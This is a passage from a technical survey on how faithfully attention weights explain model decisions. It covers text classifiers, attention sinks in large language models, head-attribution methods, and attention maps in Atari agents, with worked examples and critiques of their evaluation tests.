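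Kobayashi and colleagues also used a German–English translation model to match each English word to a German one. In the best layer, choosing the word with the longest weighted vector instead of the largest weight reduced the error from 29.8% to 25.0%. But they measured the error against word pairs that people had marked, so the result is evidence that the new measure is more plausible, while the argument that it is more faithful depends on the arithmetic.

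Length has a limitation of its own, because it says nothing about direction. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel out, and a long vector can push the output away from the model's eventual answer. The gradient does include direction. Since $c = \sum_i a_i v_i$, the gradient of an output $y$ with respect to an attention weight is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial c} \cdot v_i$$

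The derivative of the output with respect to the attention weight $a_i$ is positive if a little more of the value vector $v_i$ would raise the output and negative if it would lower it. Multiplying this derivative by $a_i$ estimates how much location $i$ contributed, with the correct sign as long as the output responds roughly linearly.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu and colleagues measured how often explanations are wrong about whether an input supports or opposes a model's answer. They removed the part of the input with the largest explanation weight and checked the model's confidence in its original answer. If the weight was positive and the confidence rose, they counted a violation, because the removed part had been working against the answer. They used nine datasets of text and images and averaged the results over three ways of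 removing an input.

| Explanation | Violations, non-transformer models | Violations, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weight × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Weight × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

The transformers in this test answered questions about images, and their attention weights were hardly better than random ones at showing whether an input supported or opposed the prediction. Using vector lengths helped only a little, since a length is never negative. In one Yelp review, the customer praised the "good service" but called something else "horrible garbage". The model classified the review as negative, and the two phrases pushed that prediction in opposite directions, but the attention map could only show both as supporting it.

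The test is somewhat harsh on attention, because it takes every positive weight to mean that the input supported the answer. Someone who reads a bright region only as "this mattered" isn't assuming that. The test also favours the gradient, because both concern the model's confidence in its chosen answer. Even so, people commonly take a highlighted word as a reason for the prediction, and in the transformers that interpretation was wrong almost half the time.

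### Training models to have more faithful attention

Instead of correcting the map afterwards, researchers have tried to train models whose attention weights are more informative. Tutek and Šnajder wanted each hidden state to stay close to the word beneath it. In one of their methods, called tying, they added a penalty to the training loss,

$$\frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

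where $h_t$ is the hidden state at word $t$, $e_t$ is the vector that represents the word before the encoder processes it, $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In another method, the classifier also had to predict words that the researchers had hidden from it, so it had a reason to retain information about individual words.

On IMDB reviews, tying lowered the F1 score only from 88.3 to 87.1, but it made the model depend much more on its attention. Shuffling the attention weights lowered the tied model's score by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 for the ordinary model. Tying also roughly doubled an estimate of how much information the hidden states retained about their words.

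These results show that the weights affect the output and that the hidden states resemble the words. A faithful map over the words requires both, but the results don't show that the most heavily weighted word is the most important one. The benefit shrank in deeper networks. With three recurrent layers, shuffling lowered the tied IMDB model's score by 21.3 points and the ordinary model's by only 1.4. Tutek and Šnajder say the method is "by no means" foolproof and worry that even one bad explanation could affect an important decision.

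Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, gave every word in the vocabulary a learned score that doesn't depend on context. The model multiplies each hidden state by this score as well as by its attention weight:

$$c = \sum_i a_i\, s_i\, h_i$$

where $s_i$ is the score of the word at position $i$. To test the resulting explanations, they deleted words from the text itself. This is more demanding than erasing weights, because it checks whether the explanation identifies the right words and not just the right hidden states.

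The gains came mostly from ranking words by attention weight times gradient. With the simplest version of the method and one common type of attention, the average share of words deleted before the prediction changed fell from 32% to 17%. For hospital records about anaemia, that was about 44 words instead of 220. Ranking by attention weight alone improved much less, from 44% to 39%. The raw weights became slightly worse at picking out the single most important word. Deleting the top-ranked word changed 7.3% of predictions after the modification, down from 8.4% before.

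This fits the formula, since part of each word's influence now lies in $s_i$, which the gradient includes but a map of the $a_i$ leaves out. Chrysostomou and Aletras produced a better explanation method that uses attention, but they didn't make the ordinary attention map much more faithful.

A more direct approach is to train attention to match human explanations. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained classifiers to judge how one person or thing in a sentence felt about, or affected, another. Annotators had marked the words that justified each label, and Zhong and colleagues added a training loss term that penalised attention that differed from these marks. This improved accuracy, for example from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA, a collection of news text, when the model only had to classify the sentiment.

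To check faithfulness, they masked each word in turn and found the one that lowered the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words a person would have to inspect, in descending order of attention, before reaching it. On GFBF, a smaller dataset whose labels record whether one thing is good or bad for another, the training reduced the count for correct predictions from 8.46 words to 2.02. Annotations for just 100 examples reduced it to 2.06. In the sentence "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the word with the most attention changed from the target, "Medicare", to "hurt".

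On MPQA, the trained attention looked better to people but was not faithful. In about 700 evaluations comparing maps from the two models, crowd workers judged the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and the ordinary attention 87.9% of the time. When they had a preference, they chose the trained attention almost twice as often. Yet a person going through the words in order of trained attention would have had to check 16.98 words on average to find the most influential one. The words ranked above it received 68.8% of the attention, compared with about 50% expected from a random ranking.

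Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations caused this, but they didn't test that explanation. Annotators typically marked more than four words in MPQA and fewer than two in GFBF, so the MPQA marks included words the model didn't need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". Whatever the cause, a developer could not have told from the crowd workers' approval that the map was wrong.

### Attention sinks in large language models

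The classifiers in these experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Current language models have many attention heads in many layers, and their attention maps have the further problem that most heads give a large share of their attention to an attention sink, a token that carries little information.

The sink is usually the first token, which is often only a marker for the beginning of the text. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model. The first token received 46.7% of the attention averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer.

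A head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, as BERT's heads do with separators. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why the first token is a convenient place. In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so every later token can attend to the first. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector contains no information from the rest of the text.

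The token's meaning seems to matter little. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes models trained with a fixed token at a chosen position. Near the beginning, the fixed token drew attention away from the first token, but when it was placed beyond about the sixteenth position, the first token became the sink again. Sinks also occur in diffusion language models, which produce a text by revising it over many steps. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the sink in these models can move from step to step, so ignoring the first token would not be enough to remove the sink from an attention map.

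Erasing a sink can give opposite results depending on whether the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a head puts 83% of its weight on a sink whose value vector is almost zero. Without rescaling, erasing the sink barely changes the head's output. With rescaling, the rest of the output becomes $1/(1-0.83)$, or about 5.9, times as large. The sink contributes almost no information, but its weight keeps the head's output small. This may help explain Xiao and colleagues' finding that a language model processing a long stream of text breaks down if the first few tokens are dropped from its memory.

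Leaving the sink out of the attention map and rescaling the remaining colours would make the map easier to read, but it could mislead, because a head that was nearly switched off would appear to attend strongly to the word with the second-highest weight.

Researchers also disagree about whether sinks carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis arguing that the sink contains global information that influences what the model writes. The same paper notes that vision-language models, which process images as well as text, also have sinks on image patches with little information. A background patch that is bright on an attention map may therefore be a sink rather than a sign that the model used what the patch shows.

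### Learning which heads to use

Getting a single attention map from so many heads requires combining them, and the simplest way is to average. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* why averaging can fail. They gave the language model Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report.

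Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. It gives each source, such as a sentence in the prompt, the score

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $s_i$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete random sets of sources from many training examples and measure how the probability of the model's original answer changes. They then adjust the coefficients so that the scores predict these changes. After that, scoring the sources of a new answer requires only the attention weights.

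Suppose one head gives sentence A a weight of 0.6 and sentence B 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The average is 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, so B looks more important. If the deletions show that only the first head's attention predicts how the answer changes, AT2 can give the second head a coefficient of zero, and A then scores higher than B.

To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring sources and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They also deleted random sets of sources and checked whether the scores ranked the effects correctly. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many erasures for every new answer, while using a fraction of the computation. This held even for models where averaging the heads was quite inaccurate. AT2 worked both for passages supplied in the prompt and for the model's own written reasoning. Using it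 to remove unimportant passages also improved the models' answers on HotpotQA, a question-answering test.

This is good evidence that attention weights contain useful information about what influenced an answer. But researchers needed erasures to find out which heads to use, and couldn't have read the coefficients off an attention map. AT2 is also limited because it gives each head one coefficient for all texts, although a head may be informative in some contexts and not in others. And because it adds up the scores of separate sources, it can't properly represent redundancy. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one alone may have no effect, while deleting both changes the answer.

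In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rank a model's internal components instead of its inputs. They take two prompts with different correct answers and run the model on the first, replacing the outputs of low-ranked components with their outputs on the second. Training adjusts the ranking so that the model still gives the correct answer to the first prompt, whether few or many components are left intact.

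The method came first on a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. But a score of about 1 would mean that the components left intact reproduced the full model's preference for the right answer, and a higher score means they exaggerated it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also report a measure based on how often the reduced model still prefers the right answer, on which their method did consistently well.

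An investigator could use such a ranking to decide which heads' attention maps are worth examining. The ranking also covers the network's MLP blocks, which process each token separately and have no attention weights. If these blocks rank highly for some behaviour, no attention map will show what they computed.

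## An Atari agent that reads the screen through attention

The DeepMind agent that played Space Invaders has a much simpler structure than a large language model. It has only four attention heads, all in one layer, and everything the policy receives from the current frame passes through them. Mott and colleagues built it this way so that people could see what information the agent used. *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) had already combined attention with memory in an Atari agent and presented the attention maps as showing the agent's focus. In Breakout, that earlier agent's map seemed to follow the ball, but the agent averaged 11 points a game, against 241 for a standard network without attention.

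### One frame through the network

A frame of an Atari game is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. The DeepMind agent first processes it in a "vision core". Two convolutional layers slide small learned filters over the image and produce a coarser grid. A recurrent layer called a ConvLSTM then combines each location of the grid with its neighbours and with what the layer has stored from earlier frames. The output is a 27 by 20 grid with 128 numbers at each location. Eight of these form the location's key and the other 120 form its value.

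A weighted sum discards position, because adding up the same vectors in a different order gives the same total. To preserve position, Mott and colleagues attach 64 fixed numbers to every key and every value. Each is a product of two waves across the screen, such as

$$S_{ij} = \cos(\pi u i / h)\,\cos(\pi v j / w)$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the row and column, $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the grid, and $u$ and $v$ set the frequencies of the waves. Together the 64 numbers identify the location, much as coordinates would.

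A second recurrent network, an LSTM, holds the agent's memory of the game. A small network turns the LSTM's state from the previous step into four queries, one for each head. Each head compares its query with the keys at all 540 locations to get its weights, then adds up the weighted values. The four sums, which Mott and colleagues call answers, go to the LSTM together with the queries, the previous action and the previous reward. The last layers compute the action probabilities and the value estimate from the LSTM's output. The agent then repeats its chosen action for four game frames before it receives a new frame.

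### The bottleneck

Excluding the position numbers, the grid of values contains 540 × 120 = 64,800 numbers, while the four answers contain 4 × 120 = 480. Mott and colleagues call the summation a severe spatial bottleneck. If a head spread its weight evenly, its answer would be an average of the whole screen, and a single bullet would barely affect it. Training should therefore concentrate the weights on the locations that matter for the task. The queries don't depend on the current frame, so the memory has to select information from the screen rather than receive all of it and filter out the excess.

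The bottleneck is a fairly good reason to trust the dark regions of the maps, but a weaker reason to expect narrow, readable maps. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that a head can spread its attention evenly without blurring information, because the vision core can distribute information across channels of the value. Suppose the core writes a 1 into channel 7 wherever there is a bullet and a 0 everywhere else. If every location has a weight of 1/540, channel 7 of the answer is 1/540 when there is one bullet and 0 when there is none. Later layers can multiply that difference by 540, and the agent would then react perfectly well to the bullet even though its attention map was a uniform grey. In the Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders frames that Mott and colleagues examined, some heads were sharply peaked and others were diffuse.

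### Performance and the source of the queries

Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 57 Atari games. They report human-normalised scores, where 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human player. The attention agent's median score was 407.1%, compared with 284.5% for a feedforward baseline, a deeper network with neither attention nor memory. A baseline with an LSTM had a median of 45.0%, but it is a poor comparison because it failed almost completely at several games that the other two played well, including Pong.

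The bottleneck therefore doesn't seem to reduce performance much overall, though results vary widely between games. In Amidar, the attention agent scored 1,138.9% and the feedforward baseline 50.9%. In Chopper Command, the attention agent scored 12.3% and the baseline 5,885.2%. A conference reviewer of Mott and colleagues' paper asked whether the attention maps gave any indication of why the agent did badly at such games. The question matters because developers most need an explanation when an agent fails, and the published analysis concentrates on games the agent plays well.

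Mott and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the queries come from memory. They trained two variants on seven games. One used learned queries that stayed fixed during play, and the other used no queries and computed the attention weights from the length of each key.

| Game | Queries from memory | Fixed queries | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
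| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

The median fell from 541.1% to about 275% for both variants. Mott and colleagues report significant drops in six of the seven games, but the Enduro scores are practically equal, so five is more accurate. They attribute the Seaquest result to the enemies' regular pattern, which leaves little need for decisions that depend on earlier events. Luck in training may also have contributed, since the normal agent scored 546.5% on Seaquest in the main experiment and only 28.2% in this one.

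The same reviewer pointed out that the experiment doesn't separate two advantages of queries from memory: they can reflect the agent's situation in the game, and they can change over time. The reviewer suggested training an agent with a learned attention map for each time step, which would have only the second advantage. Whichever advantage matters more, the drop in scores suggests that this agent relies on its attention mechanism more than many film-review classifiers do. But because the queries come from memory, where the agent attends depends on its history, so the current frame alone can't fully explain an attention map.

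### Scanning, tripwires, "what" and "where"

The attention maps most often highlighted the player, enemies, power-ups and the displayed score. In the overhead maze games Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, bright tracks also ran from the player along the corridors. Mott and colleagues interpret this as scanning possible future paths, and report that when there was a ghost ahead, the agent produced or followed another path. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, they describe attention acting as a tripwire. It first spreads over the area around the ball, then narrows to a spot on the ball's path, and the paddle moves when the ball reaches that spot.

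Their evidence for these patterns is a selection of frames and videos. They don't report how often the ship dodged after a bullet crossed a tripwire, or how often it made the same move when nothing had crossed. Without both numbers, it is hard to tell whether the agent uses the bright spot as a tripwire or the spot just happens to travel beside the ship. Researchers at the time often made claims about behaviour from heat maps without testing those claims.

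The distinction between "what" and "where" has a firmer basis, because it follows from how the agent computes its scores. Eight numbers in each query match the part of the key that depends on the screen, and the other 64 match the fixed position numbers. The score at location $(i,j)$ is therefore a sum of two parts:

$$e_{ij} = \underbrace{\sum_{l=1}^{8} q_l K_{ijl}}_{\text{what}} + \underbrace{\sum_{l=1}^{64} q_{8+l}\, S_{ijl}}_{\text{where}}$$

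A query with zeros in its last 64 entries (the "where" part) would pick out an object anywhere on the screen, while one with zeros in its first eight (the "what" part) would pick out a particular location regardless of what was there. Mott and colleagues coloured the attended locations red if the "what" part was larger and blue if the "where" part was larger. In the racing game Enduro, one head attended to the horizon using a mixture of the two, then shifted to "what" once it was tracking a car. A second head used mostly "where" and stayed on the road just ahead of the player. A third used mostly "what" and followed the player's car and the score.

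The colours are less reliable than the formula suggests. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the "what" part at every location would make every attended location redder without changing the attention map. Comparing how much each part varies across the screen would be better, since only that variation affects where the weight goes.

### The fish in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and shoots at fish and other enemies, which arrive at regular times and places. An agent might therefore have memorised when to turn and fire, without its attention influencing its actions. To rule this out, Mott and colleagues pasted an extra fish into the frames at the beginning of a game, coming from the left, which never happened in training. Without the added fish, there was nothing there to shoot at. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and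 turned away. The fish was only in the images and not in the game itself, so the shot couldn't destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again.

The reviewer who had asked about failures found this test "extremely convincing". The test is good evidence that the agent reacts to fish and not just to the clock. It also shows that attention can move to an object in an unfamiliar place. Since attention is the only route from the screen to the policy, some information about the fish must have passed through the heads.

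The test is weaker evidence about the attention map. A competent Seaquest agent with no attention mechanism might also shoot at a new fish. Because adding the fish changed both the attention and the behaviour, the test can't show that the bright cells over the fish carried the information that made the submarine turn. A stronger test would leave the fish on the screen and set the weights on those cells to zero in every head. If the submarine still turned, the information must have come from other cells. Mott and colleagues also describe only one such sequence and don't report how often the agent reacted this way.

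### Blurring in Ms. Pac-Man

For their second check, Mott and colleagues compared the attention maps with saliency maps made using Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method. They ran a trained agent for more than 200 normal frames of Ms. Pac-Man, then made two saliency maps for the last frame, one for the agent's action probabilities and one for its value estimate. They did the same for the feedforward baseline.

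Blurring changed the policy mostly in areas close to the player, and these matched the areas where one attention head had high weights. The areas where blurring changed the value estimate matched those of a different head, whose high weights were further along the corridors. In the baseline, the value estimate depended mostly on the displayed score.

This result matters for interpreting the scanning pattern because, in this kind of agent, the value estimate helps with training but doesn't choose the move. Someone who saw the long bright track and concluded that the agent turned left because the left-hand corridor was clear could be relying on the wrong head. That head's information also enters the memory, so it might affect a later move, but the blurring test measures only the immediate effect.

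Mott and colleagues judged the match by eye and give no measure of agreement. Some match is also to be expected whatever the bright areas mean. Where all four heads have weights near zero, blurring can have little effect unless it changes neighbouring cells or draws attention to the blurred spot, so the dark areas of the two maps will tend to coincide. The saliency maps may also miss some influences because they are based on action probabilities rather than the raw scores behind them. If the agent already gives a move a probability of 99.9%, a large change in the scores can leave that probability almost the same.

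### Removing the small weights

The third check altered the attention weights themselves. In each head, Mott and colleagues set to zero every weight below a tenth of the head's largest weight and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. The trained agent then played 15 times with this cutoff and 15 times without it. The table gives the score with the cutoff as a percentage of the normal score.

| Game | Relative score |
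|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

Mott and colleagues conclude that the agent mostly uses information from high-attention regions. The results support this, but the uncertainties are wide enough that a loss of a fifth of the score in Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man would not be surprising. Changes in individual decisions may also not show up in the total score if they are rare or cancel out.

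The cutoff shows that the heavily weighted locations are enough for the agent to play about as well as before, but not that each of them matters. Suppose a head attends to four locations and the ship moves left whenever the head's output exceeds 0.5.

| Location | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.03 | −0.1 |

The output is 0.602, so the ship moves left. The cutoff of 0.062 removes C and D, and after rescaling the output is 0.652. The ship still moves left, so the map passes the check. But removing A, the brightest location, raises the output to 1.58, and the ship still moves left. The ship stops only when B is removed, because the output falls to about 0.003. A person looking at the map would probably have attributed the move to A.

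A head with diffuse attention can also pass the check easily. If its largest weight is 0.01, the cutoff is 0.001, which is below the roughly 0.0019 that each of the 540 locations would get if attention were perfectly even. The cutoff could therefore leave most of the head's locations in place and have little effect. The head's map would highlight much of the screen, and the unchanged score would not show which part of the highlighted area the agent needed.

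### Neighbouring cells and earlier frames

Each cell of the attention map covers 8 by 8 pixels when drawn over the game, but the vector at that cell comes from a larger area. The filters of the two convolutional layers overlap, so each cell takes in a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, and a single pixel away from the screen's edges contributes to between four and nine cells. The ConvLSTM then combines each cell with its eight neighbours, which enlarges the patch to 36 by 36 pixels, about 20 times the area shown on the map. It also uses what the cell and its neighbours stored at the previous step, so information can travel one cell further at every step and could cross the whole width of the screen in little more than a second of play. Recurrent text encoders mix words in the same way, but the ConvLSTM mixes cells in two dimensions and over time.

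A small example with three neighbouring cells shows the effect. There is a bullet in the right-hand cell, so the inputs are 0, 0 and 1. Suppose the vision core adds half of each neighbour's input to a cell's own, which gives values of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the attention weights are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the output is

$$0.05 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.5$$

Nine-tenths of the output comes through the middle cell, where the screen is empty. Removing the bullet lowers the output to 0, but painting over the middle cell's pixels doesn't change it. The attention map therefore shows which vector the agent used but misidentifies the part of the screen that mattered. A tripwire beside the ship could work this way, with the bullet in a neighbouring cell.

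Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, found such displacements in the DeepMind agent's published maps. In Space Invaders, one head's attention on the enemies was too far to the upper left, and another's was too far to the lower left. Their companion website, *pay attention to windows*, lists four games whose maps look almost random to them, including Boxing and Crazy Climber, which the agent played at 743.6% and 643.9% of the human level. They blame the overlapping filters, and their own agent uses non-overlapping filters before its attention layer.

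However, they judged all these maps by eye and were promoting a rival method. A map that looks random might still correctly show which vectors the agent used. They also report that their own maps were clear and accurate in all 57 games, regardless of how well the agent scored. Clear maps are easier to read, but it would take a separate test to show that they are faithful.

Research on other agents suggests that ConvLSTM layers can store and extend plans, as well as spread information about objects to neighbouring cells. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a ConvLSTM agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent stores its plan in certain channels of its grid, where a high number at a square means that a box there will later be pushed in a particular direction. Filters of 3 by 3 squares, the same size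 as in the DeepMind agent, extend the plan one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers erased what the 59 plan-storing channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found planned moves stored at the matching squares of a similar agent's grid. They could also change the plan by adding vectors at chosen squares in the last layer, which made the agent walk a longer route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random vectors. In preliminary work on a small version of Pac-Man, they could read from the grid which squares the agent would leave during the next 16 steps.

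If the DeepMind agent's vision core did something similar, the heads that highlight corridors in Ms. Pac-Man might be reading a route that the core had already computed and stored there, rather than checking for ghosts. The attention map would look the same either way. This is only a possibility, because the Sokoban agents have no attention heads and do much more recurrent computation per step than the DeepMind agent, whose single ConvLSTM layer runs once. Researchers could investigate it by altering the stored vectors, as Bush and colleagues did, while leaving the screen unchanged.

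### Actions that depend on memory

Even a perfect map of the current frame would leave out part of what determines the action, because the LSTM carries information from one step to the next. Suppose its memory is a single number, updated by

$$m_t = 0.8\, m_{t-1} + c_t$$

where $c_t$ is what attention delivers at step $t$, and the ship moves left whenever $m_t$ is above 0.5. The agent attends to a bullet at step 1, so $c_1 = 1$. At steps 2 and 3 it attends to its own ship, which adds 0. The memory goes from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64, and at step 3 the ship moves left. In another game with no bullet, the memory is still 0 at step 3 and the ship stays put. The frame and the attention map at step 3 could be identical in both games.

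In the real agent, the bullet might also change the next queries, and the ConvLSTM has its own memory, so the two maps might differ, but they still might not show the bullet. Someone who watches the whole video is more likely to find the cause than someone who sees a single frame, though the video doesn't show how long the agent retained anything or which earlier frame it used.

The comparison with saliency maps couldn't detect this dependence because it blurred only the last frame. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, citing an agent that needs earlier frames to work out how fast a ball is moving. A direct test would be to show the agent the same frame after different histories, or clear its memory just before the frame, and see whether its action changed.

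Mott and colleagues' evidence supports their caution that the maps may not fully explain a decision. It does not establish their stronger claim that building attention into the agent gives more assurance than other methods that the attended regions cause its actions. To establish that, they would have had to change the attention on those regions and observe what the agent did. Of their three checks on a trained agent, only the cutoff changed the weights directly, and it removed weights that were already dark on the map.

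## Atari agents with an inverted attention mask

Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) altered another Atari agent's attention much more drastically than Mott and colleagues had. In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they inverted the agent's attention map, swapping bright and dark areas, and the agent's scores fell almost to the level of random play.

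### Separate masks for the policy and the value estimate

The agent is called Mask-Attention A3C, after A3C, a training algorithm in which many copies of an agent play at the same time. Convolutional layers and a ConvLSTM turn each frame into a grid of features. The network then splits into two branches, one for the policy and one for the value estimate. Each branch computes its own features $F$ and its own mask $M$, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each location, and multiplies the two:

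$$F'_p = F_p \cdot M_p \qquad\qquad F'_v = F_v \cdot M_v$$

The last layer of the policy branch computes the action probabilities from $F'_p$, and the last layer of the value branch computes the value estimate from $F'_v$. A bright patch on the policy mask can therefore be attributed to the policy, which was difficult with the DeepMind agent because all its heads supplied both outputs.

Mask-Attention A3C applies a sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, to each location's score $z$ separately, so the mask values don't have to sum to a fixed total as softmax weights do. The mask could be 0.9 everywhere or 0.1 everywhere. A network with mask values half as large and features twice as large would choose exactly the same actions, so a location's brightness in the mask has no fixed meaning.

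The mask also keeps the locations separate instead of adding them together. Each one reaches the last layer at reduced strength and has its own learned weights there. If the mask reduces a feature to a tenth of its strength, a weight ten times as large can fully restore its influence. The DeepMind agent's bottleneck gave some reason to trust the dark regions of its maps. These agents lack that bottleneck, so a dark region is safe to ignore only if its mask values are extremely close to zero.

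### The inversion test

Itaya and colleagues replaced the policy mask $M$ with $1 - M$ and kept the rest of the trained network unchanged. (This inversion wouldn't make sense for softmax weights, which sum to 1. Over the DeepMind agent's 540 locations, the inverted weights would sum to 539.) They reasoned that an unchanged score would mean the mask contributed nothing to the agent's actions, and a large drop would mean it contributed a lot.

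The table gives the model's mean scores over 100 games with each mask. The last column is the share of the agent's advantage over random play that remained after the mask was inverted.

| Game | Normal mask | Inverted mask | Random play | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 | −1.1% |
| Space Invaders | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 | 1.5% |
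| Beamrider | 27,671.1 | 2,063.9 | 356.5 | 6.3% |
| Fishing Derby | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 | 14.4% |
| Seaquest | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 | 3.0% |

The agent's performance clearly collapsed, though it kept some skill in Beamrider and Fishing Derby. A version with a mask only in the policy branch collapsed just as badly.

Itaya and colleagues report the results as percentage drops from the normal score, all above 90%. The 99.1% drop for Fishing Derby means little because scores in that game can be negative. It matches the result of adding a constant to both scores to make the inverted-mask score 1, and a different constant would give a different percentage.

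The test does not assess the value mask, because inverting that mask in a trained agent could not change the moves or the score. As evidence for the value mask, Itaya and colleagues report that it shrank and the value estimate fell as the pellets in Ms. Pac-Man or the invaders in Space Invaders disappeared. A direct test would be to invert the value mask and measure whether the agent became worse at predicting its future rewards.

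### What the collapse proves

The collapse proves that the policy uses its mask, since inverting the mask would have changed nothing if the later layers had ignored it. This is more than Mott and colleagues established by removing small weights, but it doesn't show that the agent acted because of the highlighted objects.

Inverting the mask could make the score collapse even if the mask weights every part of the screen equally. Suppose the mask is 0.9 everywhere, and the ship in Space Invaders dodges when the masked signal from a bullet exceeds 0.5. A bullet with a signal of 1 gives 0.9, so the ship dodges. After inversion the mask is 0.1 everywhere, so the same bullet gives 0.1 and the ship doesn't dodge and gets hit.

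Inversion also lowers high mask values and raises low ones at the same time. In the next example, the submarine in Seaquest turns left if the total is positive and right if it is negative. The second column shows what each location would contribute with a mask value of 1.

| Location | Full contribution | Mask | Masked contribution | Inverted mask | Contribution after inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
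| Submarine | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fish | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Seabed | −1.5 | 0.05 | −0.075 | 0.95 | −1.425 |
| Total | | | 0.825 | | −1.325 |

Inversion reverses the turn entirely because it brightens the seabed. The brightly highlighted fish has no effect on the turn. Dimming the submarine and the fish without brightening the seabed would leave a total of 0.025, so the submarine would still turn left.

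Something like this could easily happen in a trained network. While the mask suppresses the seabed's features, they barely affect the action, so training does little to correct them. Inverting the mask then passes them at nearly full strength to layers that weren't trained to handle them. The agent may play badly because the features those layers receive are unfamiliar.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) raises the related objection that real inputs might never produce the altered weights in Jain and Wallace's swaps. Vashishth and colleagues provide some evidence of how much unfamiliar weights can matter. On one text task, a model trained with equal weights on every word scored 10.4 points below the normal model. When they imposed equal weights only after normal training, the score fell by 29.4 points. Much of the larger drop therefore seems to occur because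 the model had no chance to adapt to equal weights.

Itaya and colleagues also trained ordinary A3C agents without masks, which amounts to training with a mask of 1 everywhere. These agents averaged 662.0 on Breakout, slightly more than the 640.0 of the agent with masks, and scored within 14% of it in every other game except Seaquest. An agent therefore doesn't need a mask to play Breakout well, even though one trained with a mask can't play when that mask is inverted.

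In Seaquest, only the agent with both masks learned to surface for oxygen, so the agent without masks averaged just 2,728.2 points. Itaya and colleagues credit the masks with emphasising the oxygen gauge. They may be right, but they show only the best of five training runs for each design, so one lucky run could account for the difference.

### Better controls

*Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification* (2021), a paper on image recognition, treats reversed attention as one of several possible replacements for the learned attention map, along with random and uniform attention. It defines the effect of attention as the difference between the normal prediction and the prediction made with a replacement map and the same features. The measured effect therefore depends on the replacement, and inverting a mask whose values are close to 0 or 1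 is nearly the largest change possible.

A uniform mask set to the normal mask's average would keep the overall brightness but remove all information about location. If the agent still played well, the location of the bright areas would not matter. In the example above, the uniform value would be about 0.62 and the total about −0.31, so the submarine would turn the wrong way. That would show that the mask's pattern mattered without showing that the fish did.

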